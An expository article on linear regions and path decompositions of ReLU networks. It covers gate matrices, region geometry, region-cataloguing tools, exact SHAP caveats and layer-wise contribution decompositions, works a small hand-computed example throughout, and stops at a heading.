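# Linear-region and path decompositions of piecewise-linear neural networks

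## Piecewise-linear networks, gates and linear regions

A piecewise-linear neural network is a neural network that divides its input space into finitely many pieces and computes an affine function on each, meaning a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. The best-known examples use rectified linear units (ReLUs) and have been used in speech processing, computer vision, medical imaging and game playing. The whole function can be very complicated, because it may have an enormous number of pieces, each with its own coefficients. Near almost any input, though, it is a single affine function, and one can write down its coefficients exactly.

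A family of explanation methods relies on an elementary property of the ReLU and the geometry that follows from it. Some multiply the network's layers together to get the coefficients that apply to a given input. Others split the result by layer or by unit, or expand it into a sum over all paths from an input to the output.

### Layers, units and gates

A feedforward network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each unit (or "neuron") in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, its bias. The layer's weights form a matrix W, with one row per unit, and its biases form a vector b. If h is the output of the previous layer, these sums are z = Wh + b.

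An affine function of an affine function is again affine, so a stack of purely affine layers is equivalent to a single layer. The units in the hidden layers, those between input and output, therefore apply a nonlinear function to their sums. The ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The output layer usually leaves its sums unchanged.

The same function is also a product:

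ReLU(z) = g · z, where g = 1 if z > 0 and g = 0 otherwise.

The factor g is the unit's gate, which passes the sum through unchanged when open (g = 1) and blocks it when closed (g = 0). All of the unit's nonlinearity is in g, which can take only two values. For a whole layer, D is the diagonal matrix of the gates, and the layer's outputs, called activations, are D(Wh + b).

Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, wrote the rectifier in this form, with a diagonal matrix of 0s and 1s for a hidden layer. They wanted to compare deep networks with shallow ones by counting the linear pieces each can produce. Chen, Garudadri and Rao (2022), in *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions*, trace this representation to that paper. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear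 Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, improved the counts and made an observation more relevant to interpretation. They showed that tracking which linear piece each layer uses for a given example lets one recover and visualise the weights that connect the input to any hidden unit, a technique they called a byproduct of the theory. The study of how networks partition their input space predates both the 2013 and 2014 papers. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) mentions earlier work on networks with two hidden layers that used the ReLU without naming it, and describes 2014 as a revival of interest.

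### A network small enough to compute by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output:

- u = ReLU(W1 x + b1), with W1 = [[1, 1], [1, -1]] and b1 = (0, 1)
- v = ReLU(W2 u + b2), with W2 = [[1, -1], [-1, 1]] and b2 = (0, 2)
- y = 2 v1 + v2 - 1

Each inner bracket is a row of a matrix, so u2, for instance, has the summed input x1 - x2 + 1. Two inputs, A = (2, 1) and B = (0, 1.5), are enough for most purposes.

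| Unit | Summed input | At A: sum, gate, activation | At B: sum, gate, activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | x1 + x2 | 3, open, 3 | 1.5, open, 1.5 |
| u2 | x1 - x2 + 1 | 2, open, 2 | -0.5, closed, 0 |
| v1 | u1 - u2 | 1, open, 1 | 1.5, open, 1.5 |
| v2 | -u1 + u2 + 2 | 1, open, 1 | 0.5, open, 0.5 |
| y | 2 v1 + v2 - 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

An input's activation pattern is the list of all its gates. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a string with one entry for every unit. In the order u1, u2, v1, v2, input A has the pattern 1111 and input B has 1011. Some strings never occur. For example, no input has a pattern that begins 100, because when u1 is open and u2 is closed, the sum of v1 equals u1, which is positive.

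Now hold the pattern of A fixed and substitute. With every gate open, u1 = x1 + x2 and u2 = x1 - x2 + 1. Then v1 = u1 - u2 = 2 x2 - 1 and v2 = -u1 + u2 + 2 = 3 - 2 x2. The output is

y = 2(2 x2 - 1) + (3 - 2 x2) - 1 = 2 x2.

The formula no longer contains a maximum, and x1 has dropped out. Similarly, in a network of any size, fixing the gates makes each layer an affine map. The composition of these maps is also affine, and its coefficients are given by the product of the weight matrices with the closed units removed.

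### The region around an input

The formula y = 2 x2 holds for as long as all four gates stay open, which gives four conditions on the input:

- u1 is open if x1 + x2 > 0
- u2 is open if x1 - x2 > -1
- v1 is open if 2 x2 - 1 > 0, so x2 > 0.5
- v2 is open if 3 - 2 x2 > 0, so x2 < 1.5

Together these conditions describe a horizontal strip between the heights 0.5 and 1.5. The strip is bounded on the left by the line x2 = x1 + 1, between the corners (-0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and is unbounded on the right. Input A lies halfway up, so a change of more than 0.5 in x2 in either direction takes it out of the region, while x1 can grow without limit. The first condition is redundant because wherever the second and third hold, x1 + x2 is greater than 2 x2 - 1, which is positive. The line x1 + x2 = 0 only touches the region at its lower left corner.

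Input B lies on the far side of the slanting line. The conditions for its pattern are x1 - x2 < -1 and 0 < x1 + x2 < 2, and its region shares the whole slanting wall with A's region. On A's side of the wall, v2 switches along the horizontal line x2 = 1.5. On B's side, u2 is zero, so the summed input of v2 is 2 - x1 - x2 and the unit switches along x1 + x2 = 2. The two lines meet on the wall at (0.5, 1.5), where the boundary of v2 bends. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call such boundaries "bent hyperplanes" (a hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on). Except for special choices of weights, a first-layer boundary is straight, and a later one can bend only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

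Each region is nevertheless convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The two endpoints of such a segment have the same gate pattern. The sums in the first layer are affine in the input, so along the segment each sum stays between its values at the endpoints. A sum that is positive at both endpoints therefore never reaches zero, and no first-layer gate changes. This means the first layer acts as a fixed affine map along the whole segment, so the sums in the second layer are affine there too, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

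Each unit contributes an inequality that defines a half-space, the set of points on one side of a hyperplane, and the region is the intersection of these half-spaces. The inequality for a unit in a deep layer depends on the gates in earlier layers, so it would be different on the other side of a wall. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, show layer by layer that the inequalities are still correct for every input in the intersection. Any input that satisfies the first layer's inequalities has the assumed first-layer gates, so the second layer's inequalities are correct for that input, and so on to the last layer.

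Most of the literature calls the resulting sets convex polytopes. Stargalla and colleagues use "polyhedron" in general and reserve "polytope" for bounded sets, so they would not call the region of A a polytope, because it is unbounded on the right. In a network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every sum by the same number and leaves every gate unchanged. The regions are therefore cones, as *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) notes, and none is bounded except the origin, if that counts as a region.

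### What counts as a region

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) calls the pattern a "configuration", and *REALM* (2026) calls the regions "activation cells". These differences in naming are harmless, but the phrase "linear region" is more of a problem. Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions of it in use. Some definitions depend on the gates and others only on the function. Some require a region to be connected, or to have the full dimension of the input space. One small network with six hidden units has between three and seven regions, depending on the definition.

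Hanin and Rolnick distinguish the two main senses of "linear region". They define an activation region as a set of inputs with one activation pattern, and a linear region as a connected piece of input space inside which the function's slope never jumps. A linear region can be larger than an activation region. If all the gates in a layer are closed, the output no longer depends on the input, and many patterns of the other gates yield the same constant. A linear region that combines activation regions in this way may have any shape, and the convexity argument does not apply to it. For typical weights the two notions nearly coincide, because most activation regions have slopes of their own. For exact explanations, it is more convenient to define a linear region as an activation region, which is convex and therefore connected, and on which the network computes one affine function.

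An input is regular if no unit's summed input is exactly zero, the point at which the unit switches. A small enough step from a regular input doesn't change the sign of any sum, so the network computes the same affine function at all nearby inputs. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) defines a unit's boundary as the set of inputs where its sum is zero, and the regions as what remains when all the boundaries are removed. Boundaries are normally thin, like the lines above, so a randomly drawn input has zero probability of landing on one.

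The small network contains an exception. Where x1 + x2 < 0 and x1 - x2 < -1, both u units are closed, so the summed input of v1 is 0 - 0 + 0 = 0 over an entire wedge of the plane, and none of these inputs is regular. This is harmless because the output is constant there (y = 1), but the definitions treat the wedge differently. Stargalla and colleagues count a sum of zero as closed, which makes the wedge a region like any other, whereas Hanin and Rolnick use strict inequalities and so exclude it. The exception arises because the bias of v1 is zero, and any other value would remove it. Such exceptions are harder to avoid in a network without biases, because there a fully closed layer puts every later unit on its switching point.

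### Other parts of a network

Little of this depends on the ReLU. The leaky ReLU, max(ηz, z) with a small positive η, multiplies a negative sum by η instead of 0. *Mad Max* (2018) lists it as piecewise affine along with the ReLU and the absolute value, which multiplies a negative sum by -1. Chu and colleagues allow activation functions with any finite number of intervals, each with a slope and an intercept. A unit's entry in the pattern then records which interval its sum falls in. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the activation regions are still convex for every activation function of this type.

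Max-pooling, common in image networks, outputs the largest number in a group. It works like a set of gates with one open, and the same gate stays open as long as its number exceeds each of the others, which is again a list of linear inequalities. A convolution applies the same few weights at every position of an image. This is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix with many zeros and repeated entries, so a convolution is linear and needs no gates. Average pooling is linear for the same reason. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each activation, divides by a standard deviation, then rescales and shifts the result. At test time the mean and standard deviation are stored constants, so the operation is affine and can be merged into the neighbouring layer. During training they are computed from the current batch, so the operation is not affine.

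Three components of modern language models are not piecewise linear. The GELU activation is z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. Its "gate", Φ(z), increases smoothly from 0 to 1 and is not constant on any interval. Softmax attention takes weighted averages over the positions in a text, and it computes the weights from exponentials of products of activations, so the input in effect multiplies itself. Layer normalisation resembles batch normalisation, but for each input it computes the mean and standard deviation from the same activations it normalises, even at test time. A network with any of these components generally has no regions on which it is exactly affine.

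### Jacobian, attribution and contribution

The Jacobian J of a network at an input is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, with one row for each output and one column for each input. At a regular input of a piecewise-linear network, J holds the coefficients of the local affine function. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) point out in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* that J and the output at a single point together determine that function, with constant c = f(x) - Jx. At input A the Jacobian is (0, 2) and c = 2 - (0 · 2 + 2 · 1) = 0, in agreement with y = 2 x2. For a network with a single output, standard software computes J in one backward pass, without first working out the inequalities of the region. For a classifier, the affine function gives the scores before the final softmax or logistic step, which turns them into probabilities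 and is not piecewise linear.

An attribution is a rule that divides a network's output among its inputs, or among the units, biases or routes inside it. The signed share that each one receives is its contribution. The simplest rule multiplies each coefficient in J by the value of its input. At A, x1 contributes 0 and x2 contributes 2, which add up to the output. Chu and colleagues, and later Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, based interpretation toolkits on these local coefficients, which are appealing because they involve no approximation and are the same for every input in a region.

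Within A's region, x1 has a coefficient of zero and no effect on the output, but it helps determine whether an input is in that region. If x2 stays at 1 and x1 falls from 2 to -0.5, the input crosses the slanting wall to where u2 is closed and x1 has a nonzero coefficient, and the output falls from 2 to 1.5.

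## The affine formula of a region as a product of matrices

To write out the matrix product for the small network, take a regular input, hold its gates fixed, and let D1 and D2 be the gate matrices of the two hidden layers. The network then computes

- u = D1(W1 x + b1)
- v = D2(W2 u + b2)
- y = W3 v + b3

Inserting the first line into the second and the second into the third gives y = Jx + c, where

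- J = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1
- c = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3

A zero on the diagonal of D1 removes a closed unit from the calculation by cancelling its row of W1, its entry of b1 and its column of W2. Each bias is multiplied by all the matrices applied after it, so c is a sum with one term per layer. Adding hidden layers makes the product longer but does not change its form. Sudjianto and colleagues prove the formula for ReLU networks of any depth, and Chu and colleagues derive it for every piecewise-linear activation function. If a unit is on a piece with slope r and intercept t, then r replaces the gate on the diagonal, and t is multiplied by the matrices of the later layers, like a bias.

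In the small network W3 = (2, 1) and b3 = -1. At A every gate is open, so D1 and D2 are identity matrices and drop out:

- W3 D2 W2 = (2 - 1, -2 + 1) = (1, -1)
- J = (1, -1) W1 = (1 - 1, 1 + 1) = (0, 2)
- c = (1, -1) · (0, 1) + (2, 1) · (0, 2) - 1 = -1 + 2 - 1 = 0

This is y = 2 x2 again. At B the gate of u2 is closed, so D1 has the diagonal (1, 0) and turns (1, -1) into (1, 0). Then J = (1, 0) W1 = (1, 1) and c = 0 + 2 - 1 = 1, so the formula is y = x1 + x2 + 1. At B it gives 0 + 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, which matches the output in the table. Closing only the gate of u2 changes both coefficients and the constant.

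The derivation only needs each layer to be affine before its gates act. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, use this to cover graph networks, whose input is a matrix X with one row of features for each node of a graph. A layer multiplies X from the left by a matrix A, which mixes neighbouring nodes, and from the right by a weight matrix W, which mixes features. Stacking the entries of X into a single vector turns the two multiplications into one multiplication by a larger matrix, which contains every product of an entry of A with an entry of W. The rest of the derivation is unchanged. Villani and McBurney treat convolutional and recurrent networks as special cases and extend the result to layers that act on tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions. Layers that multiply two sets of activations together, as in long short-term memory networks, lose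 the affine form because the product of two affine functions is generally quadratic, even with every gate fixed.

### Three ways to compute the formula

One can compute a region's affine formula by multiplying the gated matrices, probing the network with its gates frozen, or using automatic differentiation. Each method starts with a forward pass to find the gates. The amount of computation they need is easy to compare on a network that Chu and colleagues trained on pictures of clothing. It has 784 inputs (one per pixel), hidden layers of 8 and 2 units, and two output scores, so one forward pass takes 784 · 8 + 8 · 2 + 2 · 2 = 6,292 multiplications.

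Chu and colleagues multiply the gated matrices starting from the input. By their count, the number of multiplications for each layer after the first is its number of units, times the number of units in the layer before, times d + 1, where d is the number of inputs and the extra 1 accounts for the constant. Here the total is (2 · 8 + 2 · 2) · 785 = 15,700. Multiplying in this order also produces the affine formula for the summed input of every hidden unit, and therefore all the inequalities that define the region.

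Probing finds c and J by running inputs through the network. Replacing each ReLU with its stored gate makes the network affine everywhere. The zero vector then returns c, and a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere returns c plus column i of J, so d + 1 passes are enough. With the gates of A frozen, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 0, 0 and 2, which gives c = 0 and J = (0, 2). Without freezing, the network returns 2 instead of 0 at (0, 0), where v1 is closed. For the clothing network, 785 full passes take about 4.9 million multiplications. Nearly all of these are in the first layer, where multiplying W1 by a vector with a single 1 just selects a column. Skipping those multiplications leaves 15,700, the same number as the gated product. Probing is still convenient when a layer exists only as code, as a convolution usually does, because it doesn't require writing out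 the layer's matrix.

Automatic differentiation multiplies the same matrices starting from the output. For one score, it carries a single row of numbers back through the layers, which takes 2 · 8 + 8 · 784 = 6,288 multiplications, about as many as a forward pass. Computing the constant c = f(x) - Jx takes another 784. The total for both scores is 14,144, hardly less than for the gated product, but the gap grows quickly as the layers get wider. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units on top of another of the same size adds 785 million multiplications to the gated product and only one million to each backward pass. However, computing the region's inequalities as well requires a separate backward pass for each hidden unit.

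We can therefore explain a single prediction without surveying the network's regions. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, built a tool called ReLU Region Reasoning that does this. It reads the gates for one sample, computes J and c by the matrix product, and reports how much each feature adds to the class score and to the final probability. They applied it to five tabular data sets, ranging from 150 iris flowers to 253,680 health-survey records, using networks with one to three hidden layers, the largest having 16, 8 and 4 units. They also applied it to convolutional networks for images of digits and clothing. The tool reproduced individual predictions exactly, as the algebra guarantees.

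They also propose using the formula for exact what-if analysis, in which a developer changes a feature and immediately calculates the new output. The result is exact only if no gate switches. According to the formula at A, raising x2 from 1 to 2 will raise the output from 2 to 4, but v2 closes on the way and the network outputs 5.

### Collecting the regions that contain data

OpenBox, the method of Chu and colleagues, builds a catalogue of formulas from the training set. It computes the activation pattern of each training example and, if the pattern is new, stores the region's affine formula and inequalities. If a later example falls in an unlisted region, OpenBox adds an entry for that region. The algorithm visits only regions that contain data, so the catalogue has at most one entry per example. Barua and colleagues describe OpenBox as computationally demanding on the mistaken grounds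 that it analyses every linear region.

Chu and colleagues tried this on 20,000 artificial points in the plane and on two pairs of clothing categories, ankle boots against bags and coats against pullovers, with 8,000 training images for each pair. They compared the results with LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input. On 600 sampled test images from each pair, the stored formulas reproduced the network's probabilities exactly. LIME's probabilities were wrong, by a wide margin for coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Chu and colleagues also compared the coefficients for each image with those for its nearest neighbour. The two sets pointed in exactly the same direction for about half the images, as they must when both images share a region. The rest did not match exactly, but were still much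 closer than LIME's.

Sudjianto and colleagues call the same procedure "unwrapping" and provide it in a software package, Aletheia. They ran it on four data sets: a noisy wave with one input, two concentric circles, Boston house prices, and credit applications from the scoring company FICO. They also applied it to a real home-lending case with 55 variables, using a network with only ten hidden units. Together, the two papers give a fair idea of how many data points fall in each region.

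| Data | Source | Hidden units | Training examples | Occupied regions | Examples per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | Chu and colleagues | 22 | 20,000 | 266 | 75 |
| Boots and bags | Chu and colleagues | 10 | 8,000 | 78 | 103 |
| Coats and pullovers | Chu and colleagues | 10 | 8,000 | 23 | 348 |
| Wave | Sudjianto and colleagues | 160 | 1,600 | 64 | 25 |
| Circles | Sudjianto and colleagues | 160 | 1,600 | 530 | 3 |
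| House prices | Sudjianto and colleagues | 40 | about 400 | 155 | 2.6 |
| Credit applications | Sudjianto and colleagues | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 1.1 |
| Home lending | Sudjianto and colleagues | 10 | 6,568 | 62 | 106 |

These counts are all tiny compared with the number of possible patterns, which is 2^22, or about 4.2 million, for 22 hidden units and about 10^48 for 160. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the strong correlation between the gates of different layers. That is part of the reason, but a catalogue built from data also can't contain more regions than there are examples. The credit network's 7,423 regions are a tiny fraction of 10^48, but they are close to this limit, since nearly every applicant has a separate region. The wave example better illustrates a network that uses few regions, because its 1,600 points on a line could have fallen in many more than 64.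 The maximum for a network of that shape is on the order of 40^4, or 2.56 million, according to the growth rate that Sudjianto and colleagues quote.

The examples are also spread unevenly across regions, which averages don't show. Chu and colleagues trained a second version of each network with weights constrained to be non-negative and mostly zero. In this version, one region held 7,874 of the 8,000 coats and pullovers, and another held all but 12 of the boots and bags. For the coats and pullovers, they suggest that the network puts a few difficult images in other regions so that a linear classifier can separate the rest more easily.

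Their own figures are evidence against that reading. The large region's linear classifier is right on 89.4% of the training images in that region. Even if it misclassified the other 126, it would be right on 88% of the full set, while an ordinary logistic regression trained on that set reached only 84.7%. So the 126 images outside the region can't account for the difference between the two classifiers.

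In the networks of Sudjianto and colleagues, many regions contained either a single example or, for classifiers, examples of only one class. These made up 52.9% of the regions for house prices, 84.9% for the circles and 98.2% for the credit applications. They regard the formulas of such regions as unreliable and a sign of too many parameters, and they restrict local interpretation to regions with a reasonable number of examples. Both papers count consistency as an advantage of exact formulas, but a shared explanation has little use in a region with only one example.

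### Merging and flattening

Sudjianto and colleagues merge the sparse regions. Their algorithm groups neighbouring regions with similar coefficients and constants, absorbs groups with too few examples (fewer than 30, say) into the nearest large one, and then fits a new linear or logistic model to the data in each group. An optional last step, flattening, builds a network with a single hidden layer and one unit per group, initializes each unit with its group's coefficients, and fine-tunes the whole network.

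They repeated the procedure 100 times on each data set. For the credit applications, an average of 1.55 groups remained, and the merged model did slightly better than the network on held-out data, with an AUC of 0.805 against 0.800. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) They conclude that logistic regression captures all the structure in this data set. The circles require a curved decision boundary, and merging into about nine groups lowered the AUC from 0.917 to 0.872. On the wave, merging raised the mean squared error from 0.049 to 0.072. Flattening did better than merging in some cases and worse in others, but flattened networks consistently beat networks of the same size that started from random weights.

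In the home-lending case, 14 of the 62 regions had a single loan or a single outcome, and merging left three regions. In the largest, with 5,602 loans and a 46% default rate, the borrower's credit score and the ratio of the loan to the value of the home mattered most. In the second, with 747 loans that mostly defaulted, the dominant factor was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. In the third, with 219 mostly sound loans, the factor that stood out was whether the loan was made before or after the 2007 financial crisis. The AUC on held-out loans rose from 0.832 to 0.839.

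These are useful results about lending data, but the merged models no longer describe the original network. Their new coefficients are fitted to the recorded outcomes, and the network is used only to sort loans into groups. Sudjianto and colleagues also report p-values and confidence intervals for the new coefficients and call the outcome exact and consistent, though it is exact only for the merged model. The statistical tests treat the groups as given, although the same data shaped them, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

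### Finding every region

A catalogue built from data omits any region that contains no example. Listing every region is harder. The small network has 16 conceivable patterns but only seven regions, counting the wedge where both u units are closed. There are three regions with both u units open, two with only u1 open, one with only u2 open, and one with both closed.

*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) finds all the regions inside a bounded part of the input space that the user chooses. Suppose this is the square where both inputs run from -3 to 3. The algorithm first finds which first-layer units switch somewhere inside the square, using linear programming to decide whether any point satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Here both units do, and their lines cut the square into four cells. The search starts in one cell, crosses each of its walls into the neighbouring cells, and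 continues until it finds no new cells. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each cell with the second layer's units, whose affine formulas on that cell come from the gated product. This splits the four cells into the seven regions.

Wei and colleagues prove that the search misses no region of positive volume. A straight line can join any two regions in a convex area, and shifting one endpoint slightly makes the line cross the walls one at a time. Each crossing is a step the algorithm would also take. Their framework covers convolutions, pooling, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and batch normalisation with stored constants.

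The difficulty is the number of regions. By the bound in *AffineLens*, a layer of m units cuts a d-dimensional area into at most C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ... + C(m, d) cells, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from m. With 40 units, the bound is 821 for two inputs and about 1.1 trillion for the 35 inputs of the credit data, and each further layer can multiply the number again. Typical networks stay far below this worst case, and the usual reference is Hanin and Rolnick's finding that deep ReLU networks have surprisingly few activation patterns. Sampling can't determine how far below the bound a given network lies, because uniform sampling becomes exponentially worse at finding small regions as the number of inputs grows, as Wei and colleagues note from earlier work.

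Regions can be slow to find even when there are few of them. In *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, Villani and Schoots (2023) search through the activation patterns and use linear programming to discard those that no input can produce. They cite Hanin and Rolnick for the small number that remain, but the search still has to rule out the others. On randomly initialised networks with three hidden layers, the running time grew exponentially with the number of units and was already about 100 seconds with six units in the first layer and five in the second.

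Villani and Schoots want the full list so that they can rewrite a deep network as one with three hidden layers. The first layer of the new network measures how far the input violates each inequality of each region, and also passes the input along. The second layer has one unit per region, which adds up that region's violations and is zero only if there are none. The third layer computes the affine formula of every region and subtracts infinity times the region's total violation, with the convention that infinity times zero is zero. Every formula except the right one drops to minus infinity, and the ReLU turns it into zero. (Each formula appears twice with opposite signs, so that negative outputs survive as well.)

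At B, for example, x1 - x2 is -1.5, which violates the condition x1 - x2 > -1 of A's region by 0.5. Multiplying this 0.5 by infinity eliminates A's formula, 2 x2, while B's own formula remains and gives 2.5. A large finite number could not replace infinity, because points just across a region's boundary can violate the inequality by an arbitrarily small amount.

The new network can give wrong outputs on the walls between regions, although Villani and Schoots state that it agrees with the original at every input. The point (0, 1) lies on the wall between the regions of A and B and satisfies both regions' inequalities. The new network therefore adds the values of both formulas, each correctly 2, and outputs 4. A randomly drawn input almost never lies on a wall, so the error matters little in practice.

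The shallow network's second layer needs a unit for every region, so the network is essentially the list of regions in another form, and it gets harder to read as that list gets longer. As a demonstration, Villani and Schoots decomposed a network with 16 hidden units trained on two measurements of iris flowers. The test flowers, 40% of the data, all fell in five regions. They summarised each region by the smallest box around it, but admit that these boxes become less faithful as the number of inputs grows.

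### Exact SHAP values

Villani and his co-authors also promise exact SHAP values in both papers. SHAP is an attribution method that divides the difference between the output at an input x and a baseline output among the input's features, using a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised for cooperative games. To compute one feature's share, SHAP takes some of the other features from x and the rest from a reference input, then measures how much the output changes when the feature switches from its reference value to its value in x. The share is a weighted average of these changes over all choices of which other features come from x. With n features there are 2^n such mixed inputs, so software normally estimates the average.

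The SHAP values of an affine function can be computed exactly. Switching feature i from its reference value r_i to x_i changes the output by J_i(x_i - r_i), regardless of the other features' values, so this change is the feature's SHAP value. If all the inputs involved lie in one region of a ReLU network, the matrix product gives J_i, and the calculation takes little compute.

Villani and McBurney correctly state the condition that every mixed input must lie in the region of x. In an appendix, they add that replacing a value will probably move the input to a different region most of the time. For that general case, they give a second formula that evaluates each mixed input with the coefficients of its own region. This formula is exact, but it is the definition of SHAP written out in full, so it saves no computation. The 35 features of the credit data would require 34 billion mixed inputs.

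Villani and Schoots instead put the condition on the references. They argue that if the references come from a distribution inside the region of x, the SHAP value of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean under that distribution. Their proof relies on the network being affine at every reference in the region. But SHAP also evaluates the network at points that take some features from x and the rest from a reference. These points can lie outside the region, because convexity only guarantees that the region contains the straight line between x and the reference.

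For example, in the small network, let x be A = (2, 1), with output 2, and let the reference be (-0.2, 0.6), which lies in the same region and has output 1.2. The mixture (2, 0.6) stays in the region and has output 1.2. The mixture (-0.2, 1) crosses the slanting wall into the region of B, where the output is 1.8 instead of the 2 that A's formula gives. The SHAP value of x1 is the average of its two possible effects, 1.2 - 1.2 = 0 and 2 - 1.8 = 0.2, which is 0.1. For x2 the effects are 1.8 - 1.2 = 0.6 and 2 - 1.2 = 0.8, which average 0.7. The supposedly exact formula gives 0 and 0.8. Both pairs add up to the correct difference of 0.8, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

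References inside the region are therefore not enough. The formula holds if the region contains the whole axis-aligned box with x and the reference at opposite corners, because the mixed inputs are the corners of that box. References are usually drawn from the entire data set, so they will rarely meet this condition when the data are spread over hundreds of regions.

Restricting the references to one region also means that the SHAP values compare an input only with others that share its activation pattern, and there may not be any. In the credit network of Sudjianto and colleagues, about 7,900 applicants occupy 7,423 regions, so at least 6,900 regions contain exactly one applicant. If the references are the training examples in the region, each of these applicants is their own only reference, and every feature gets a contribution of zero.

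## Forward and backward products and the contribution of a unit

The Jacobian J = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1 gives the effect of the input on the output, but it doesn't show what each hidden layer does. To find that out, we can split the product at a hidden layer. The product of the matrices on the input side gives the effect of the input on that layer, and the product of those on the output side gives the effect of that layer on the output.

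For a network with L hidden layers, let h_k be the activations of layer k, where h_0 = x is the input and layer L+1 is the output layer.

- The forward product up to layer k is F_k = D_k W_k ... D_1 W_1.
- The backward product down to layer k is G_k = W_(L+1) D_L W_L ... D_(k+1) W_(k+1).

We include the gates of layer k in the forward product F_k, so G_k multiplies the layer's activations, not its summed inputs. G_k F_k = J wherever we split the product.

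At input A every gate is open. The forward product up to layer u is W1, and up to layer v it is W2 W1 = [[0, 2], [0, -2]]. The first column is zero because raising x1 by 1 raises both u1 and u2 by 1, and each v unit depends only on their difference. The backward products are (1, -1) down to layer u and (2, 1) down to layer v.

Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, build the forward product up to the last hidden layer of an image classifier and apply the output weights to the result. In a network without biases, F_k x is the vector of activations in layer k. With biases, each activation also includes a contribution from the biases of layer k and earlier layers. The activations at A split as follows.

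| Unit | From x1 | From x2 | From biases | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| u2 | 2 | -1 | 1 | 2 |
| v1 | 0 | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| v2 | 0 | -2 | 3 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The shares of an activation can be negative, even though the activation itself never is. For example, the activation of v2 is 1, the sum of a share of 3 from the biases and a share of −2 from x2.

### Contributions at each layer

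The contribution of a unit is its activation multiplied by its entry in the backward product, which is its backward coefficient. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, uses this definition for image classifiers and points out that it gives a complete decomposition of the output at every layer:

y = G_k h_k + G_(k+1) D_(k+1) b_(k+1) + ... + G_L D_L b_L + b_(L+1)

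The first term is the sum of the contributions in layer k, and the others are the bias terms of the layers above it. The proof starts at the last hidden layer, where the equation is the definition of the output, y = W_(L+1) h_L + b_(L+1). If the equation holds at layer k, replacing h_k with D_k(W_k h_(k-1) + b_k) turns the term G_k h_k into G_k D_k W_k h_(k-1) + G_k D_k b_k. The first part is G_(k-1) h_(k-1), the sum of the contributions in layer k-1, and the second part joins the bias terms. The equation therefore holds at layer k-1, and repeating this step proves it for every layer down to the input.

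| Layer | Activations at A | Backward coefficients | Contributions | Bias terms above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | -1 | 2 |
| u | (3, 2) | (1, -1) | (3, -2) | 2 - 1 = 1 | 2 |
| Input | (2, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | -1 + 2 - 1 = 0 | 2 |

Each row accounts for the whole output, so adding contributions from different rows would count the same signal more than once.

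Activation and contribution need separate names because an active unit can lower the output. At A, u2 has an activation of 2 but a contribution of -2. Raising its activation by 1 lowers v1 by 1, which lowers the output by 2, and raises v2 by 1, which raises the output by only 1, so its backward coefficient is -1. A list of the most active units would include u2 without showing that it lowers the output. At B, its backward coefficient is still -1, but the unit is closed and contributes nothing.

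A unit's contribution is also different from the effect of deleting the unit. The two are equal if the later gates stay frozen, in which case deleting u2 at A raises the output from 2 to 4. In the actual network, deleting u2 also closes v2, and the output rises to 5. For u1, the effects have opposite signs. Its contribution is 3, the largest in the layer, so deleting it with frozen gates would lower the output from 2 to -1. But deleting u1 from the actual network closes v1 and raises v2 to 4, so the output rises to 3.

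In large networks the bias terms can outweigh the contributions. Grabska-Barwińska decomposed the scores that two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, gave to the class "gazelle" for a picture of a gazelle. VGG-16's score of 23.7 was the sum of the contributions in its sixth layer and the bias terms of the ten layers above. ResNet-50's score was 18.3, but in many of its layers the contributions added up to a negative number, and the bias terms made up the difference.

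### Gradient times input

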